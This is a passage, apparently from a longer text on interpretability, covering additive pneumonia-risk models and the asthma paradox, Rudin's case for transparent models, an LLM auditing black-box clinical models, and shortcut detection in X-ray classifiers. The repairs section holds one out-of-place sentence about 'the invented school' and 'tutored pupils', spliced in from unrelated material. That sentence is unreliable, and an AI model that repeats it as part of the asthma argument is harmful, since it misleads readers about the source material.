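The theorem is less helpful as a reason to trust a model. To apply it, an inspector would already have to know that the model copes with all these changes, which is much of what the check is meant to establish. The theorem also doesn't show that the causal model sits in some readable part of the network, because the proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. Richens and Everitt tested the recovery on 1,000 small simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, which are far simpler than a hospital.

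They do expect that an agent robust to fewer changes has learned part of the causal structure. This suggests adding a column to the hospital's table for the changes the model must handle. If the hospital will use the model only on its own wards, with the same mix of patients, a rough association between blood pressure and disease may be enough. If it plans to use the model at a clinic for the elderly, the model must have learned how age affects blood pressure, and the doctors should move age from tolerable to wanted.

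## Reading a transparent model term by term

The hospital's table of wanted, tolerable and forbidden relations is easiest to check against a transparent model, because a doctor can look at the part that handles blood pressure and see which way it points. For records made up of named inputs, one of the most accurate transparent types is the generalised additive model with pairwise terms. It computes a contribution for each input and for a few chosen pairs of inputs, and adds them up:

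g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve that training fits to one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface over two inputs. The function g puts the expected outcome on a scale where the terms can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, this scale is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and if every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces, the model is a logistic regression.

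*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) builds such models in two stages. The first stage fits the single-input curves using many small decision trees. The second ranks every possible pair of inputs by how well the pair explains the remaining errors, and keeps the best few. The researchers repeat the training on resampled versions of the data and use the spread of the results to draw each curve's error bars.

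To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and the contribution on the vertical axis. Each term averages zero over the training data, so a positive value means higher risk than average. Each additional point on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose the constant is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of dying from pneumonia. A patient aged 86 (+0.35) with a temperature above 41.5°C (+1.0) has a total of −0.85, or a 30% risk, if the other terms contribute nothing. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) examines a version of this model in which a history of asthma contributes −0.2, which would lower the patient's risk to 26%.

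Pairwise terms appear as heat maps, with colour showing the contribution. In the pneumonia model, the term for age and cancer adds the most risk for the youngest patients with cancer. To learn how the model uses age, a reader therefore has to combine the age curve with every pairwise term that includes age. Apart from the pairwise terms, a curve applies equally to every patient, so it can't average away opposite effects in different people as a partial dependence plot can. The curve still describes only the model's output, and a suppressor variable can have a steep one.

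### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and is safer for them. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

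Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The rule reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used this rule to decide whom to admit, it would have sent home patients whose good outcomes depended on being admitted. The intended task was to estimate risk before any hospital care, but the labels recorded deaths after that care.

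The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the relation too. They knew of ways to remove it, but still rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned from this that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project used logistic regression instead. Its weight on asthma also had the wrong sign, but anyone could see and change it.

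An engineer with query access could have tested the network for the asthma relation without reading its internals, by switching the asthma entry in a few hundred records and comparing the predictions. The readable rule was useful because people learned from it to run that test. The researchers had no list of the network's other possible faults to test for.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also built a much larger model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

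| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 | 0.783 |

The readable additive model scored highest on the pneumonia data, though the differences were small. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model gave up little accuracy, if any. Its flexible curves seem to account for much of its lead over logistic regression. Doctors in the 1990s study had divided age into ten bands and other measurements into similar ranges, and when Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on those bands, its score fell by about 0.01.

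### The other suspect terms

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and 10 for pairs, so a doctor could read all of them. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two problems the original study had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommend investigating before changing either term.

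The heart rate curve had a different problem. Risk was high for very slow and very fast hearts, but the model assigned the same risk to every rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The data contained no rates in that range. For 91% of patients, the recorded rate was zero, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. If another hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve that was not based on any patient's data. A held-out test could not reveal this fault, because the test records used zero in the same way.

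Other oddities are harder to judge. Predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86, then falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in insurance. They think the fall is probably overfitting, since the data include very few people that old. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) suggests instead that patients who reach 100 get more aggressive care, and Wang and colleagues mention good genes. Each explanation is plausible, and the curve can't show which is right. Doctors who had written down beforehand that risk should keep rising with age would at least know that the fall needed evidence.

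### Four repairs for the asthma term

A doctor who finds a bad relation in an additive model has several ways to repair it.

| Repair | What the engineer does | Result for asthma patients | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the term | Sets its contribution to zero | Average risk, other inputs being equal | Too low if asthma raises the risk without treatment |
| Redraw the term | Makes its contribution positive | Above-average risk | Experts have to choose the size |
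| Add the missing treatment | Adds an input for care and retrains | Separate terms for asthma and care | Requires records of asthma patients who didn't get that care |
| Change the label | Marks asthma patients as deaths and retrains | High predicted risk | The label no longer means death |

Adding the treatment as an input is the most appealing repair because it deals with the cause. Weld and Bansal propose an input for whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, and expect that asthma would then raise the predicted risk. A hospital can know about a specialist visit before admission, but it can't yet know whether the patient will go to intensive care. Engineers who used intensive care as an input would therefore have to set it to "no" for every new patient. Setting it to "no" works only if the training data include enough asthma patients who went without intensive care, and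 the invented school had no such comparison for its tutored pupils. Sicker patients are also more likely to go to intensive care, so unless the other inputs measure severity well, the model may learn that intensive care raises the risk of death.

Deleting the term is quick, needs no new data, and doesn't shift the average prediction much because each term is centred on zero. But deleting a term from a finished model differs from removing the input and retraining. Weld and Bansal explain that training extracts as much signal as it can from the available inputs, and so indirectly models the missing ones.

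Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have asthma. Of these, 5% die, compared with 12% of the others. Wheezing makes no difference to survival in either group, but 80% of the asthma patients wheeze and only 10% of the others do. A model with both inputs can learn that asthma matters and wheezing doesn't. If the engineers remove asthma and retrain, the model sees this instead:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
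|---|---|---|---|
| Wheezing | 800 with asthma, 900 without | 40 + 108 | 8.7% |
| Not wheezing | 200 with asthma, 8,100 without | 10 + 972 | 11.8% |

Wheezing now lowers the predicted risk, so most asthma patients still get a rating that is too low. The 900 patients who wheeze but don't have asthma also get a lower rating than before. Deleting the asthma term after training would have avoided this if training had assigned the whole effect to asthma. But training may divide an effect among correlated inputs, and deleting one term leaves the rest of the effect in the model. If an asthma patient's record also mentions chronic lung disease, the suspect term for that disease would still lower the patient's rating.

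Every repair needs a new check. In the retrained model, changing the asthma entry would have no effect, because asthma is no longer an input. The engineers should compare average predictions for patients known to have asthma (9.3% here) with those for everyone else (11.5%), and read the terms for related inputs. They can't rely on the held-out score, because the asthma patients in the test data also went to intensive care, so a good repair may well lower it.

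*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes an editing tool that supports some of these checks. Two physicians on the team used it to change a pneumonia model and a model of sepsis in children. For pneumonia patients over 100, they raised the predicted risk to match that of slightly younger patients. The change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and caused two false alarms, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

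Some edits depended on detailed medical knowledge. In the sepsis model, predicted risk fluctuated as children's breathing rates rose above normal. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau that the physician considered real. Moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need treatment for sepsis. The physician therefore chose an edit that only prevented the predicted risk from falling as breathing rates rose.

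It's less clear who should decide on such edits. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model that rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with a little. Five thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because people without debt have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed it anyway, one of them because they thought a model shouldn't punish people for having no debt. Another participant didn't want to change it without advice from finance experts. One of the seven warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The tool records each edit and lets users note the reason, so others can at least object later.

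### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions with serious consequences, people should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy always requires complexity, and argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful and well prepared. In a project to predict electricity failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

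Rudin also argues that post hoc explanations can't be fully faithful. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well may rely on different inputs than the model does.

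Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could give weight to race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history.

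On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS algorithm found this list by minimising the error rate plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error by at least one percentage point. A defendant can check the result by hand and object to the list's use of sex. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

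Rudin considers a rule that would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a transparent one performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require sellers to report how accurate transparent alternatives are. Rudin acknowledges that companies would struggle to charge for a three-rule model, and that finding good transparent models takes expertise and difficult computation. Some tasks might require an opaque model, though Rudin had not come across a high-stakes decision that did.

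The accuracy argument is convincing for data like the pneumonia records, and anyone selling an opaque model for such data should have to show what it gains. The argument about faithfulness applies only to simple summaries of complicated models. It doesn't apply to an intervention test, which makes no approximation because it records what the model did when one input changed. Transparency also doesn't guarantee a good objective. Anyone can read the four rules above, but they don't show whether arrests are a fair measure of crime.

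### When people misread readable models

The readmission model shows that a transparent model becomes harder to read as it grows. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs, and it had 4,456 terms. A doctor who spent one minute on each term would need 74 hours. They therefore looked at only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. The first patient, whose predicted risk of returning was 93%, had been admitted 40 times, including 19 in the past year.

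Sorting terms this way explains a prediction well, and the researchers estimate fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. Sorting is less useful for checking the model. A term that wrongly lowers a patient's predicted risk, as asthma did, would never appear among the terms that raise it most. Someone could also sort by the largest reductions, but they would still see only the patients they chose to examine.

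People can also misread small models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a linear model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's weights. People shown a model with two inputs and visible weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown a model with eight inputs and hidden weights, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

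The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, probably because the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but not for participants who saw a warning that the layout was unusual.

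These participants were members of the public using a model on one case at a time, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in it. The researchers were looking for a fault, and they chose the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights. The experiments are therefore a stronger argument against showing a model's weights to every user than against inspecting the model before release.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested something closer to inspection. They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six got an additive model with plots of its curves, and five got boosted trees with SHAP, a post hoc method that scores each input's influence. The researchers had planted several problems in the data and asked the participants about the affected inputs.

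| Planted problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| The age of 10% of high earners replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer recorded under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

The false ages produced a spike in predictions at 38, a clue much like those in the heart rate curve, but most participants missed the problem. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Participants also tended to favour releasing the model when they had noticed something suspicious, and some did so when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less often. Eleven people are too few for precise rates, but the study is a warning against assuming that a readable model has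 been checked. Writing down the expected age curve beforehand might have helped, as making an estimate first seems to have helped with the apartments.

### An audit through queries alone

If people read curves poorly, an AI system might do better, and it may not need a transparent model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a planted-flaw test using data from 19,435 stroke patients. They trained eight models on patients who joined the trial earlier. Four predicted whether a patient would die within six months, and four predicted whether a patient would be dead or dependent on others at six months. The models were logistic regressions, additive models with pairwise interactions, boosted trees and neural networks. All eight had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794 on patients who joined later, and the neural networks did slightly worse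 than the rest, which supports Rudin's view of accuracy on such data.

The researchers then made 24 flawed copies. Some predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as patients over 75 with a certain symptom. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden step at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run calculations and submit invented patients, but had access only to the models' predictions. Its instructions described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted them.

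It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses came from the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it.

The audits also produced many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 checkable reports of problems, 60% failed a test set in advance, which for most reports required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Most of the reports that failed described a real but smaller effect, usually a small step in a model built from decision trees. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. Audits of clean models produced more reports than audits of flawed ones, an average of 17 per run against 10. The first problem listed for a clean model usually did not pass the check.

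Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that would surprise a doctor. Only 11% of the 601 unexpected relationships from the clean models held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. A conventional statistical scan produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. Among the relationships that also passed a check on the training data, 33% of those from GPT-6 Astra and 30% of those from the scan held. A faithful account of a model includes the noise it has learned, so a surprising relationship should count as a hypothesis until someone tests it on new patients.

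This weakens the argument that people need transparent models to find serious faults, at least for models with a few dozen named inputs. A hospital that buys an opaque model through an interface can have an AI system audit it in about 16 minutes and then use a program to check each report. Access to the weights added little. For the two clean neural networks, it raised the R² of GPT-6 Astra's written approximation from 0.947 to 0.951 (1 would be a perfect match).

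But the planted flaws were large, and the prompt named their types. The asthma term in the pneumonia model contributed only −0.2, while every risk factor that Liu and Yang reversed had an average effect of at least 0.25. The missed reversal had an effect of 0.29. It's therefore uncertain whether such an audit would have caught the asthma relation, although a language model with medical knowledge might test asthma without a hint.

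Transparency also has two advantages that queries can't fully replace. If an additive model has no term for the laboratory code, it can't use that code directly. An auditor who changes the code in thousands of records and sees no effect on an opaque model still can't rule out that the model uses it for some untested combination of inputs. A doctor can also repair an additive model by changing one term, whereas the buyer of an opaque model has to ask the supplier to retrain it. When a high-stakes model must not use a particular relation, these advantages make a transparent model worth choosing if it is about as accurate.

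### Language models that are readable by design

Additive models work for tables of named inputs. Weld and Bansal observed in 2018 that for text, images and sound, transparent models performed much worse than deep networks. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to narrow that gap for text with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that generates blocks of text by filling in masked words. They placed a layer of named concepts between the main network and its output. In simplified form, the score for a possible next piece of text y is

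score(y) = Σ cₖ(vₖ · w_y) + rest

Here cₖ is the strength of concept k, vₖ is the direction that represents it inside the model, and w_y contains the output weights for y. The remaining term is whatever the named concepts don't capture. As in an additive model, an inspector can see how much each concept contributed, and can delete or amplify any of them without retraining the model.

To name the concepts, the researchers extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) with them. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the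 reduction didn't grow with scale. The larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder.

That is encouraging evidence that readability needn't become harder to achieve as language models grow. But only the last step is additive. An ordinary opaque network still determines how strongly each concept is present, so a concept labelled "asthma" may respond to hospital letters in general. Steerling-8B is a kind of concept bottleneck model, a family that Lee and colleagues judged to fail at predicting behaviour in new conditions. It also has 33,000 concepts, a longer list to inspect than the one in the readmission model. If "asthma" and "wheezing" share an effect, suppressing "asthma" may leave much of that effect in "wheezing".

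## Looking for shortcuts in image and text classifiers

Most image and text classifiers have no terms that a person could read, and their individual inputs have no fixed meaning. A pixel that shows a shoulder in one X-ray may show a hospital's printed tag in the next, whereas blood pressure means the same thing in every patient's record. People who inspect these classifiers therefore usually use post hoc explanations.

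### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a network sorts X-rays of children's hands by stage of growth, and in the training data every image from the pre-puberty stage carries a hospital's tag. An inspector wants to know whether the network uses the bones or the tag.

Attribution scores each pixel for its influence on the output. The simplest version is the gradient, |∂F/∂xᵢ|, where F is the network's score for one class and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. It measures how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and it can miss pixels that matter. If the score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then levels off, a pixel with brightness 2 has a gradient of zero, although blacking it out would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image x′, often all black, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image:

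IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and the pixel's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Expected Gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines. LIME hides random patches of the image, records the classifier's outputs, fits a linear model to them and uses that model's weights as the scores.

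Concept activation tests a concept that the inspector proposes. To test "tag", the inspector runs images with and without tags through the network and records its internal activity h at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and its weights give a direction v that represents the tag. The sensitivity of class k to the tag is

S = ∇ₕF_k(h) · v

S is positive if moving the activity towards "tag" raises the score for class k. The best-known method, TCAV, measures the fraction of images for which this happens. If S is positive for 92 of 100 pre-puberty images, the TCAV score is 0.92. Researchers repeat the procedure many times because a meaningless direction can get a high score by chance.

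Training-example ranking looks for the training images that most affected the network's answer on a test image. A common version uses influence functions:

I(t, i) = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, t is the test image, i is a training image, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A negative value means that giving image i more weight in training would reduce the loss on t. For example, suppose a model predicts the same number θ for everything, with loss (θ − y)²/2. Training on the values 1, 2 and 6 gives θ = 3 and H = 1. For a test value of 7, the influence of the 6 is −(−4)(−3) = −12, so giving it more weight would reduce the test loss. The influence of the 1 is −(−4)(2) = +8, so giving it more weight would increase the test loss. If nearly all the training images with the most influence on a tagged hand X-ray also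 have tags, the network may be relying on the tag.

### Wolves, horses and COVID-19

Attribution became popular partly because it exposed some memorable shortcuts. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) recall another network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Clever Hans was a real horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

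During the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on two datasets. They assembled the first as the earlier groups had, with 408 COVID-19 images from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH Clinical Center. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore also separated positive from negative images. The second dataset looked safer because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all came from one region of Spain.

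DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other dataset. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over chance. Simpler models did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers changed the Spanish labels to count an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

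The drop alone did not identify the problem. Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, arrows, and the markers that label a patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained other networks to redraw negative images as positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

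To check whether the classifiers used these features, the researchers edited the X-rays. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one half. For the positive image, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%. Random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised its log-odds by about 6.5.

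External testing alone would have missed some of these shortcuts, because it lowers a model's score only when a shortcut stops working in the new data. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. Shortcuts may therefore also account for part of the external scores of 0.76 and 0.70.

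DeGrave and colleagues conclude that such models should be explained before clinics use them, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. Anyone who knew where the images came from could have suspected a problem with the first dataset, and averaging the images from each source revealed the different side markers without any network. The maps helped by showing which of the many differences between the sources were worth testing.

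Better data may not be enough either. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, trained ten published model designs on images from 25 British hospital centres. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients but generalised poorly to patients abroad.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

A person can recognise snow or a side marker as irrelevant once a map highlights it. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They ran a planted-flaw test on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. For each dataset, they chose one class and added a signal to its training images: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or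 a blurred background.

The blur matters because some shortcuts add no object to the image that a map could highlight. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays.

Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that each flawed network relied on its planted signal by calculating a spurious score:

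score = P(network predicts class j once the signal is added | it did not predict j before)

Suppose a network classifies 200 untagged X-rays as something other than positive. An inspector adds the tag to all of them, and 178 change to positive, giving a score of 178/200 = 0.89. The study counted a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85, which would include this one. It counted a network as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every signal. For these 200 X-rays, a score below 0.1 would mean fewer than 20 changes.

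The spurious score is an intervention test, so anyone who already suspects the tag can find out whether the model relies on it without computing explanations. Explanations help only if they lead people to suspect the tag or save them from testing many wrong candidates.

The researchers compared attribution maps using an index of visual similarity. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays, with the range across four attribution methods:

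| Situation | Maps compared | A useful method scores | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Flawed network's map of a marked image, and an ideal map showing only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown signal | Flawed and clean networks' maps of an unmarked image | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Flawed and clean networks' maps of a marked image | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

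The maps pointed to the tag when the inspector knew to look at tagged images, but they didn't point to the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that maps of unmarked images don't reveal the flaw. The evidence for this is less clear, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which means their maps differed between flawed and clean networks. But an inspector normally has only one network and nothing to compare its maps with.

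The false alarms are more worrying, because maps often highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal "only the tag matters" map slightly better for clean networks (0.76) than for flawed ones (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run an intervention test, but it shouldn't replace the test.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it produced fewer false alarms, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results didn't differ significantly between flawed and clean networks. Training-example ranking picked out marked training images when the test image was also marked. But the share of top-ranked examples from the test image's class, a common sign of a good ranking, also improved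 in the flawed networks, which could have reassured an inspector.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge networks that classified dog breeds. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals but not others. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

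| Explanation shown | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the flawed network one point lower than people who saw only predictions, but their rating of 3 was still neutral. Only people who had a warning and saw concept activation clearly rejected the network, perhaps because the method names each concept it tests.

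### Why an unsuspected shortcut is harder to find

All three methods depend on a choice the inspector makes before seeing any results. An attribution map shows a tag only if the image contains one, and shows it clearly only for the class that the tag favours. If 2% of images have tags and the inspector looks at maps for 20 images chosen at random, there is a 67% chance that none of the images has a tag. Concept activation requires a collection of tagged images, so the inspector must already have thought of tags. Training-example ranking requires a tagged test image, and the inspector must also notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

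A search also produces more false alarms than a single test. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 1,000 harmless features will produce about 50 false alarms. A search therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second round of tests on fresh data.

Some methods, such as ACE, try to find the concepts automatically. ACE cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tested this kind of segmentation on their planted signals, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

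Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often do contain evidence of unknown shortcuts, though people can't see it. They first criticise the similarity scores. In a simulation, attribution maps of pure noise scored 0.996 on the measure for unknown signals and ideal maps 0.991, so it couldn't distinguish a perfect explanation from a useless one.

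Their alternative replaces the human judge with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks on computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier to tell flawed networks from clean ones using explanations from 70 of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and chance is 0.5. On flat shapes, attribution maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 and training examples between 0.80 and 0.89. On 3D shapes, attribution maps scored at least 0.98, even for images from unaffected classes with no planted signal, where a person sees nothing odd.

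This shows that "ineffective" is too strong a word for the explanations themselves, but it doesn't yet help a hospital with only one network. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as flawed or clean, and it learned about one planted signal at a time. The images were also far simpler than X-rays. The method would be much more useful if a detector trained on tags and stripes could also recognise a shortcut that nobody had planted.

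### Whether a map can reveal a single error

Hospitals may also want to show an attribution map beside each prediction, because a doctor might notice when the network relied on the wrong part of the image and ignore that prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and examined 303,768 decisions by each one, at the NIH, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision concerned one possible finding, such as fluid around the lung, in one X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were wrong, so there were many errors to catch.

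The researchers measured how plausible a map looked with a ratio they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of an image and receives 90% of the attribution, E is 1.5. They built an error detector from the network's confidence and how much its answer changed when they mirrored the image. They fitted it at the NIH, with and without E as an input, and applied it at all three sites. Their results rule out an improvement in AUC of more than 0.011 from adding E.

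For one of the networks, adding E made the detector worse by 0.023 in Hanoi. At the NIH, after accounting for confidence, flags with more chest-centred maps had been wrong slightly more often. In Hanoi they were right more often, so the detector used E in the wrong direction. Confidence was better than E at separating true flags from false ones. Keeping the more confident half of this network's flags in Hanoi reduced the false share from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest E reduced it only to 50%.

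Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for a finding, and that this evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a correct flag. When they refitted the detector with labels from each hospital, E helped identify missed findings, by up to 0.052, but still didn't help identify wrong flags. They tested only one way of summarising a map and didn't test how radiologists use maps.

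Maps can still reveal a shortcut across a dataset. A network that relies on side markers is usually right at the hospital where it was trained, so a highlighted marker there often accompanies a correct prediction. An inspector who sees markers highlighted in map after map has found a shortcut even when the predictions are correct. Maps can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Chest drains lie inside the chest, so a network that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs could produce maps with a high E for every patient.

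### Proposing shortcuts and then testing them

If people can't think of the right suspects, a language model may be able to propose them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a system that does this for text classifiers. They tried it on models that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The system works in four stages:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input.
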